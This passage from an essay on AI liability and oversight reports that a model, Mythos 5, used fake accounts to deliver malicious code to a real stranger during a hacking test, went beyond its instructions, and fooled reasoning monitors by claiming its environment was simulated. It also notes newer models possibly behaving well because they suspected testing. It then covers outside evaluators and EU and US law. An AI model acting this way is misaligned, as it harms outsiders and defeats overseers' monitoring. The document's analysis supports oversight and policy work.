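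Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When it was just whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three.

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was.

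| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did far better. But they also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved well partly because they suspected a test, so the institute could not say how much of the improvement was real.

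Anthropic is more inclined to credit better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also describes this disagreement. But in Anthropic's own replica of a similar incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models seem better, though how much better depends heavily on the test.

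GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly described its results as fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it took the targets to be fake. It still went beyond its instructions, and a model's belief that nothing is real is a weak excuse, since Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated.

### Harm without a human wrongdoer

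In the dual-use dilemma, a person does harm by misusing what someone else made, so much of the advice on it is about keeping knowledge from bad people or noticing them in time. That advice would not have helped here, because the institute's staff were legitimate users with a legitimate purpose, and checking their identity or intentions would have revealed nothing wrong.

The wrongdoer, such as Ehni's stone-thrower or a hacker using a chatbot, also takes most of the blame. When a model attacks a stranger without being told to, no person takes that share of the blame.

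Mythos 5 cannot in practice bear the wrongdoer's share of responsibility. It has no money to compensate a victim and no reputation to protect, and only people can retrain it or switch it off. This is true whether or not an AI system could ever deserve blame, which philosophers dispute. If nobody takes over the wrongdoer's share, no one answers to the victim for the harm.

The institute contributed to the danger by asking for hacking, connecting the model to the internet and going without protections that would have reduced the risk. This makes the case a less clear example of a model itself doing wrong than an attack by a model that was helping someone write a letter. But setting up a risky test is a different kind of fault from wanting to hurt someone, and the older theory offers little guidance on how to divide such fault between a maker and an honest user.

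### A keeper, an employer or a manufacturer

The Record reports that incidents like this one have raised questions about liability. People can already be held responsible for harm done by their animals, employees and products, and each comparison explains part of Anthropic's position.

Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. A dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. Mythos 5 was perhaps more like the dog at first. Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness in its models, and it could not claim ignorance of this tendency after the institute reported it.

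But Anthropic trained Mythos 5, whereas a tiger's keeper did not make the tiger dangerous. A keeper also has one animal in one place, while many organisations can run Mythos 5 at the same time, on tasks that Anthropic never sees in advance. During the test, the institute was in charge of the model, not Anthropic.

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, including some that the employer has forbidden. This fits how Mythos 5 acted, since it pursued its assigned task by unacceptable means, like a salesman who bribes an official to win a contract for the firm. But the employer's liability normally depends on the employee having done something legally wrong, and a model has no legal duties to breach. It is also unclear who the employer would be, because Anthropic is more like an agency that supplied a temporary worker, and the institute is like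 the client who set the work.

If Anthropic is compared to a manufacturer, a strong tendency to attack strangers is a defect, whatever the model intended. A manufacturer might reply that the customer had removed a safety guard, but Anthropic's approved customers also received Mythos 5 without that guard. The comparison fails after release, because Anthropic can change or withdraw the model at any time. A ladder manufacturer can't repair the ladders in its customers' garages, so it answers mostly for their condition when they left the factory.

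Anthropic is therefore responsible for the tendencies it trained into the model, as a manufacturer would be, and for what it does after learning about them, as a keeper would be. The employer analogy is the least useful of the three for judging Anthropic, although it is a good reminder that whoever sets a task should supervise the work.

### What each organisation controlled

Anthropic controlled the model's training, its testing before release and the terms on which others could use it without safeguards. Only Anthropic could correct the fault for every user. Isolating this test was up to the institute, which controlled the exercise, the internet connection and the monitoring. The institute accepted part of the responsibility, saying its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

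I would hold the institute more responsible for the attack reaching a real person, and Anthropic more responsible for the model's readiness to attack. The institute could have prevented the incident fairly easily, without solving any problem in AI research. But a customer shouldn't have to assume that a model will invent people and use them against a stranger, and other customers may have no security team.

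Neither organisation monitored the model's actions on the live internet as they happened. Both were also unprepared for an exercise in which the model ran out of legitimate options and an illegitimate one was available. Anthropic admitted this gap when it assessed four separate incidents from its own tests. It had told Claude that it had no internet access in those tests, but an outside partner had set them up wrongly and the connection was live. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it had never tested an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

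The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, even though it had the records all that time. A developer's ability to see what its models do is of little use if nobody checks. Anthropic had a much weaker excuse for not checking its own tests than for not checking customers' conversations, because the tests didn't involve any customer's privacy.

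The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It could then resume most of its testing. These changes protect outsiders from the institute's tests, but they don't protect anyone when another organisation uses Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore had a continuing duty to warn the approved organisations about this behaviour, and to insist on isolation or live monitoring for tasks likely to provoke it.

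### METR's doubts about Anthropic's assurances

Anthropic publishes its own assessment of such dangers. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knew about.

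METR, the evaluation group that had also reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July 2026. But it thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the reassurance will not last as models improve.

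They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is the more damaging criticism. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, and an assessment correctly clears 95% of safe models. If it also clears 80% of dangerous ones, a favourable result lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 9%. If it clears just 10% of dangerous ones, the same result lowers it to about 1%. A company can report the same favourable result in both cases, so readers can't tell how much it should reassure them unless they know how often the assessment clears dangerous models.

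After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, the reviewers also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and would have had no way to know it.

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in its own tests. The new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's written claim that its environment was simulated. A human hacker can also lie about a request, but here the false claim was in the record the monitors used to work out what was happening. Monitors of this kind should give more weight to what a model does, such as creating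 accounts under false names, than to the reasons it gives.

METR's review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes that didn't affect its conclusions, but readers have to trust both organisations about that. Reviewers who see only a company's account of its monitoring can find flaws in the argument, but not incidents the company missed.

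### Checking the monitoring from inside

If outsiders can't check a developer's monitoring, the developer can appear to meet a duty to monitor just by saying that it does. The duty should therefore include letting outsiders check. A developer should keep complete records of what its models do in tests and inside the company, and let outsiders search a sample of them. It should also let outsiders test its monitors with simulated attacks, as it should for human misuse, but some of these attacks should come with a convincing false explanation. Until it has done this, it should assume that its monitors miss a good deal, and rely more on measures that don't depend on them, such as isolating risky tests from the internet.

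In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Six people from METR were the first to receive this access, in October. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar but more limited agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

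People inside a company can compare its claims with the raw records and question the staff who run the monitors. They might also learn of an incident before the company has decided how to describe it, which matters because first descriptions can be wrong. In July Anthropic described the incidents in its own tests as closer to operational failures, but it later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. METR is now investigating those incidents under a separate agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

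Deeper access has already produced a disagreement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and much other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. In a companion assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

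Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A bank can't remove its supervisors after a bad report. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an auditor with such ties might have to step aside.

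These are good reasons not to treat embedded evaluators as regulators. But Gyges goes too far in denying that they can be a meaningful check at all, since METR has already publicly contradicted Anthropic on important points. Still, Anthropic chooses its evaluators. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never bypassed before. At a minimum, evaluators need a guaranteed right to tell the public when a company reduces or ends their access.

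## European and American law on products that stay under their maker's control

METR can examine Anthropic from the inside because Anthropic agreed to it, but legislatures and courts can impose duties that a developer can't withdraw from. They have long experience with dangerous products, mostly goods such as cars and lawnmowers that leave the maker's control when someone buys them. A model served by its developer stays under the developer's control. The European Union has started to write law for such products, while the United States has mostly left the problem to individual states and judges.

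### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes a *model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from a *system*, the finished product people use, such as ChatGPT. A provider puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system for its work.

Most of the Act's duties after release apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts. Others serve sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or ranking emergency calls. Suppose an ambulance service in 2028 uses a system that puts a heart attack call at the bottom of the queue, and the patient dies.

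The ambulance service is the deployer, so Article 26(5), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, requires it to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also inform the authorities and stop using the system.

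The European Commission's *Article 72*, from an online edition of the amended Act, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. One reason, according to the Commission's *Recital 155*, is that some systems keep learning after release.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the death as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause, and at most ten days after the provider or the ambulance service learns of the incident. The provider must then investigate. *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

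Article 73 also bars the provider, when investigating an incident, from altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. This matters more for a system hosted by its developer than for a lawnmower, because the developer can change a hosted system overnight. The developer can easily comply by saving a copy of the faulty version before fixing it.

If the provider does too little, Article 79 lets a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that takes unsafe toys off the shelves, order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have, so a provider can recall a system it hosts by switching it off.

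The Act makes monitoring, warning and recall legal duties, but they are meant to check whether a product works properly and hardly deal with malicious users. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone could use it to plan a murder, since the classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do.

### The most capable general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

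Article 55, in the text given by Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the models' use, and to protect the models against theft. They must also keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the developers. These duties apply to open-weight models too.

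The details are in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the code doesn't give signatories the legal presumption of compliance that an official technical standard would, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

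The code asks signatories to keep gathering information after release to check whether a model's risks are still acceptable. They can collect users' feedback, run bug bounties and watch public forums. A company that runs its own model can also analyse logs of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. If the risks become unacceptable, signatories must act, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

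Signatories must also look for serious incidents, for example in police reports, news stories and research papers. When a signatory learns that its model may have been involved in one, it must send a first report within a fixed time. The deadlines closely match those for high-risk systems.

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
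| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

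If a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge happened in France, and the developer learned that the killer had used its model to plan it, the ten-day reporting deadline would probably apply. But the report would go to a regulator, after people had died. Neither Article 55 nor the code specifies when a developer should warn the police about a user who hasn't yet hurt anyone.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can choose to talk to the developer first and make the developer's promises binding.

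Article 93 lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't repeat this condition for a withdrawal or recall, though these are more drastic, and requires only that they be necessary and appropriate.

### What applies in December 2026

Many of these rules don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the core rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with sensitive purposes, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products.

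| Rule | Who must act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 20 and 26(5): correct, recall or stop using a high-risk system | Providers and deployers | Postponed |
| Articles 72 and 73: monitor high-risk systems and report incidents | Providers | In force since August 2026, but with almost nothing to apply to |
| Article 79: order the correction or recall of a system | National authorities, or the AI Office | In force, mainly for banned practices and transparency rules |
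| Article 55: track and report incidents involving the most capable models | Developers | In force since August 2025 |
| Article 93: request the withdrawal or recall of a model | The Commission | In force since August 2026 |

The Omnibus didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. The Commission's guidance on planning the monitoring isn't due until September 2027.

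Even then, a system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A developer that keeps redesigning a system it hosts will lose this exemption sooner than one that leaves its system alone. This gives developers a reason to avoid significant redesigns, even those that would make a system safer.

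The Union justified the delay by saying that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the planned standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the Omnibus postponed the requirements without fixing this. People who think the Act demands too little have just as much reason to be disappointed, since the delay leaves most of its recall duties unused for another year or more.

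The Omnibus strengthened supervision of companies that build both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. With some exceptions, the AI Office, rather than national authorities, now supervises their systems. It can inspect offices in the Union, order a company to explain its system or preserve data, and withdraw or recall the system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

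Before finding that a company has broken the rules, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings. The company can see much of the file, and the AI Office must publish its decision, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, when an unpublished letter led it to withdraw two models. But the European procedure may be slow. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office can take four months to say whether it will.

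### The gap on misuse

The people who misused Claude in 2025 and ChatGPT in Tumbler Ridge weren't using a faulty high-risk product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act, as it applies to AI that acts on its own, gives malicious misuse "relatively little attention". The code of practice, by contrast, requires extensive measures to prevent misuse.

Some of the Union's most detailed expectations about misuse are in a document that a developer can decline to sign. A developer that declines must still comply with Article 55, but it can argue for its own way of doing so. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute part of the Act's difficulty to its assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They also argue that occasional checks don't let regulators oversee AI agents effectively or intervene in the agents' actions.

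Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps built for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without much technical work, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

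The explanatory part of the Omnibus comes close to stating a principle of continuing custody. It suggests that providers "retaining effective control" of a system, for instance through a website, could monitor misuse and offer ways to report it, as far as privacy law allows. If people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its method of release, such as open source.

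A developer that has published a model's weights can do little to correct misuse, but it is still subject to the AI Act's ban on certain practices. Although the Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes the banned practices from that exemption.

The Union could extend this approach to other serious misuse, such as help with hacking or violence. That would be harder, because a sexual image of a real person is usually recognisable as such, while a harmful question about hacking can look just like a legitimate one.

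### Product liability for what happens after release

The new Product Liability Directive gives victims a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. The directive will apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

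The old directive dates from 1985, and lawyers long argued over whether it covered software. The new one expressly covers software, including software used over the internet. It allows claims for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Businesses can't claim under it, so it would not have helped most of the organisations hacked in the 2025 espionage campaign.

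Under the old rules, a maker could usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something still within the maker's control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker has control if it can supply updates itself or through somebody else, or if it authorises another company's changes.

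Suppose a company launches a hosted chatbot in January 2027. In March the company installs an update that makes the chatbot agree with users' delusions, much as the GPT-4o update of 2025 did. A user develops a diagnosed psychosis and sues.

Because the company kept control of the chatbot, the court asks what safety people were entitled to expect in March, and it is no defence that the chatbot was safe in January. The directive allows a defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the court applies it to the whole period of control, and by 2027 flattery in chatbots is a well-known fault. The company therefore can't rely on how little anyone knew at the launch.

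The user still has to prove that the update caused the illness, which may be the hardest part. The court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the update caused the illness, provided the user shows that this is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose the company posts the weights in January instead. Another firm downloads them, retrains the model as an affectionate companion and sells access to it. The same user suffers the same illness.

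If the retraining counts as a substantial modification, the directive treats the second firm as a manufacturer, and the user can sue it. The original developer will argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. That defence seems right if the second firm's training caused the problem, but there are two complications.

Under the directive, a maker that consents to another company's changes keeps control of the product, and an open licence expressly lets people modify the model. The directive's preamble explains that a maker doesn't consent merely by making it technically possible to connect other products or services. An open licence goes further than that, but it would be strange if permission to alter a model in any way made the developer answerable for every alteration. Courts will have to decide whether such a licence counts as consent.

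The original weights may also have been defective from the beginning, for example because a few hours of retraining made the model dangerous and the developer should have expected this. The developer then can't blame everything on the second firm, but may still be exempt if it released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. A university or a hobbyist is more likely to qualify for that exemption than a company that releases a model to attract customers.

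| | Served model with a harmful update | Open-weight model that another firm retrains and sells |
|---|---|---|
| Who probably pays | The developer | The firm that retrained it |
| Can the developer say the defect came later? | No | Probably, unless its licence counts as consent |
| Who could have repaired it for everyone? | The developer | The second firm, for its own customers only |

If a criminal retrains the model for private use, there is no second firm to sue, and the victim may get no compensation. The directive does help victims in other cases, where a defect and someone else's act together cause an injury, because the other person's role doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim. A developer therefore couldn't reduce what it owes just by blaming the gunman, although the victim would first have to prove that the model was defective.

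The directive may also discourage recalls, because a court can take a recall into account when deciding whether a product was defective. According to the preamble, a recall doesn't create a presumption of a defect, but a company's lawyers may still prefer a quiet fix. American federal courts handle this better, because their rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof that the product was defective.

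### American rules on warnings and recalls

American judges often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by a private body of lawyers and judges called the American Law Institute. Its 1998 volume on products says that a seller must sometimes warn people after a sale. A reasonable seller would do so if:

- it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk;
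- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A company that sold lawnmowers through shops ten years ago may fail the test because it can't find the owners, whereas one that serves a model can show every user a message at their next login. But such a message mainly helps users, not the people whom a user threatens.

The Restatement's duty to recall is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily starts a recall and carries it out carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and a company that had to recall its old products whenever it invented a safer one might stop inventing. Government agencies are also better placed than juries to compare the costs and benefits.

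These reasons are weaker for a served model because the developer has nothing to collect, though a recall can still burden users who rely on the model. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, already recognizes a broader duty to recall than the Restatement does. Its standard jury instructions let a jury find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling or repairing a product when a reasonable manufacturer would have done so.

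The Restatement does not generally require sellers to monitor their products in use. Its commentary explains that constant monitoring is usually too burdensome, though a seller with grounds to suspect a serious new danger may have to investigate. The exception is prescription drugs and medical devices, whose makers have a continuing duty to test and monitor after sale.

The objection to monitoring is therefore practical, and it largely disappears when every use of the product passes through the maker's computers. In this respect a model developer resembles a drug company more than a lawnmower company, but it is better placed to monitor than either. It has users' conversations and doesn't have to wait, as a drug company does, for doctors to report side effects. The Restatement didn't have to address the resulting loss of privacy, because monitoring a product like a lawnmower doesn't expose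 what its users say in confidence.

These rules may not apply to AI at all. The Restatement normally defines a product as a physical object and extends the term to other things only when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an important early test of whether AI qualifies.

### Control as part of duty in *Garcia*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it heavily for months and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead.

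Conway accepted that the app was a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

The negligence part of the ruling matters most for continuing custody. In Florida, someone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others generally has a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions against it. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to establish such a duty, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk.

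Control is only part of this test, because the defendants had also created the risk by releasing the app. But the ruling suggests that a company's responsibility doesn't end at release if it keeps running the thing that creates the risk. The rules for laboratories that keep dangerous viruses rest on similar reasoning.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The case also concerned alleged harm to the company's own user, Setzer. California's courts, which may have to decide the Tumbler Ridge cases, require more than a foreseeable risk before they hold a company liable for harm that one person does to another.

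### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the European threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

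New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These deadlines look strict, but the definition of an incident is narrow. In California it covers:

- tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this results in death or injury;
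- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Probably none of the recent cases would qualify as a critical safety incident. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, but nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it, and the number of victims was well below 50. There is no public evidence that the espionage campaign did a billion dollars in damage. Mythos 5 attacked an outsider during the British test, but it injured no one and didn't try to deceive Anthropic. The 24-hour rule wouldn't have required OpenAI to call the police about its user either, because the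 rule applies only to incidents that already qualify.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also don't directly require anyone to look for incidents. California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers one. The largest developers must publish a plan for identifying and responding to such incidents, but they write it themselves. The two laws help governments learn about near-catastrophes but would do little about more common harms.

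As Perez points out, American state laws on AI require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but don't give anyone the power to stop a system. Similar gaps exist elsewhere. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in America, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could run again.

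### Does the ban on general monitoring carry over?

European law also contains a strong argument against a duty to monitor. Since 2000 it has barred governments from requiring online intermediaries, such as internet providers and social networks, to carry out general monitoring of what their users send or store. The rule is now Article 8 of the Digital Services Act. The AI Act leaves it intact, so it would apply to a chatbot that legally counts as an intermediary.

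The Court of Justice explained the reasons in two cases that SABAM, a Belgian royalties society, brought over pirated music. SABAM wanted an internet provider and a social network to filter everything their users sent or stored. The court refused in 2011 and 2012 because a permanent filter at the company's expense would burden the business too heavily, would involve examining every user's personal data, and might block lawful material by mistake.

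The argument that monitoring costs too much is weak for an AI developer, which already has to process each request to answer it. Adding an automatic check costs far less than building the service. Major developers run such checks even though no general law requires them.

The privacy argument applies fully to chatbots and may even be stronger, because someone asking a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage expects no human reader, whereas people on social networks often write for an audience. The worry about mistakes also applies, though a chatbot's refusal to answer is usually a smaller loss than the deletion of a message from one person to another.

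A chatbot developer also differs from an intermediary because its product writes its own answers. An intermediary gets legal protection because it passes on or stores other people's words, and it can lose that protection if it takes an active part. The fact that the post office doesn't open letters therefore seems a poor reason to excuse a developer from checking what its own product tells people. This is a good argument for checking the model's answers, but a weaker one for searching everything users write.

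The European rule is a good reason to reject a duty to look for anything illegal, including every insult and copied song, but it doesn't rule out a duty to look for a few specified and serious harms. Even intermediaries can have more limited duties. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a court could order Facebook to find and remove posts identical or equivalent to one the court had already found defamatory. The EU's code of practice is also consistent with a narrower duty, because it concentrates on large-scale risks and calls for methods that protect privacy.

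The Digital Services Act also sets a lower threshold for calling the police than the one OpenAI used in June 2025. Article 18 requires a service that stores users' information to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime need only be "likely to take place", not imminent. Lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a service of this kind. If it is, OpenAI's staff would have had to decide, in a European case, whether they genuinely suspected such a crime, and the company would have had to report it if they did.
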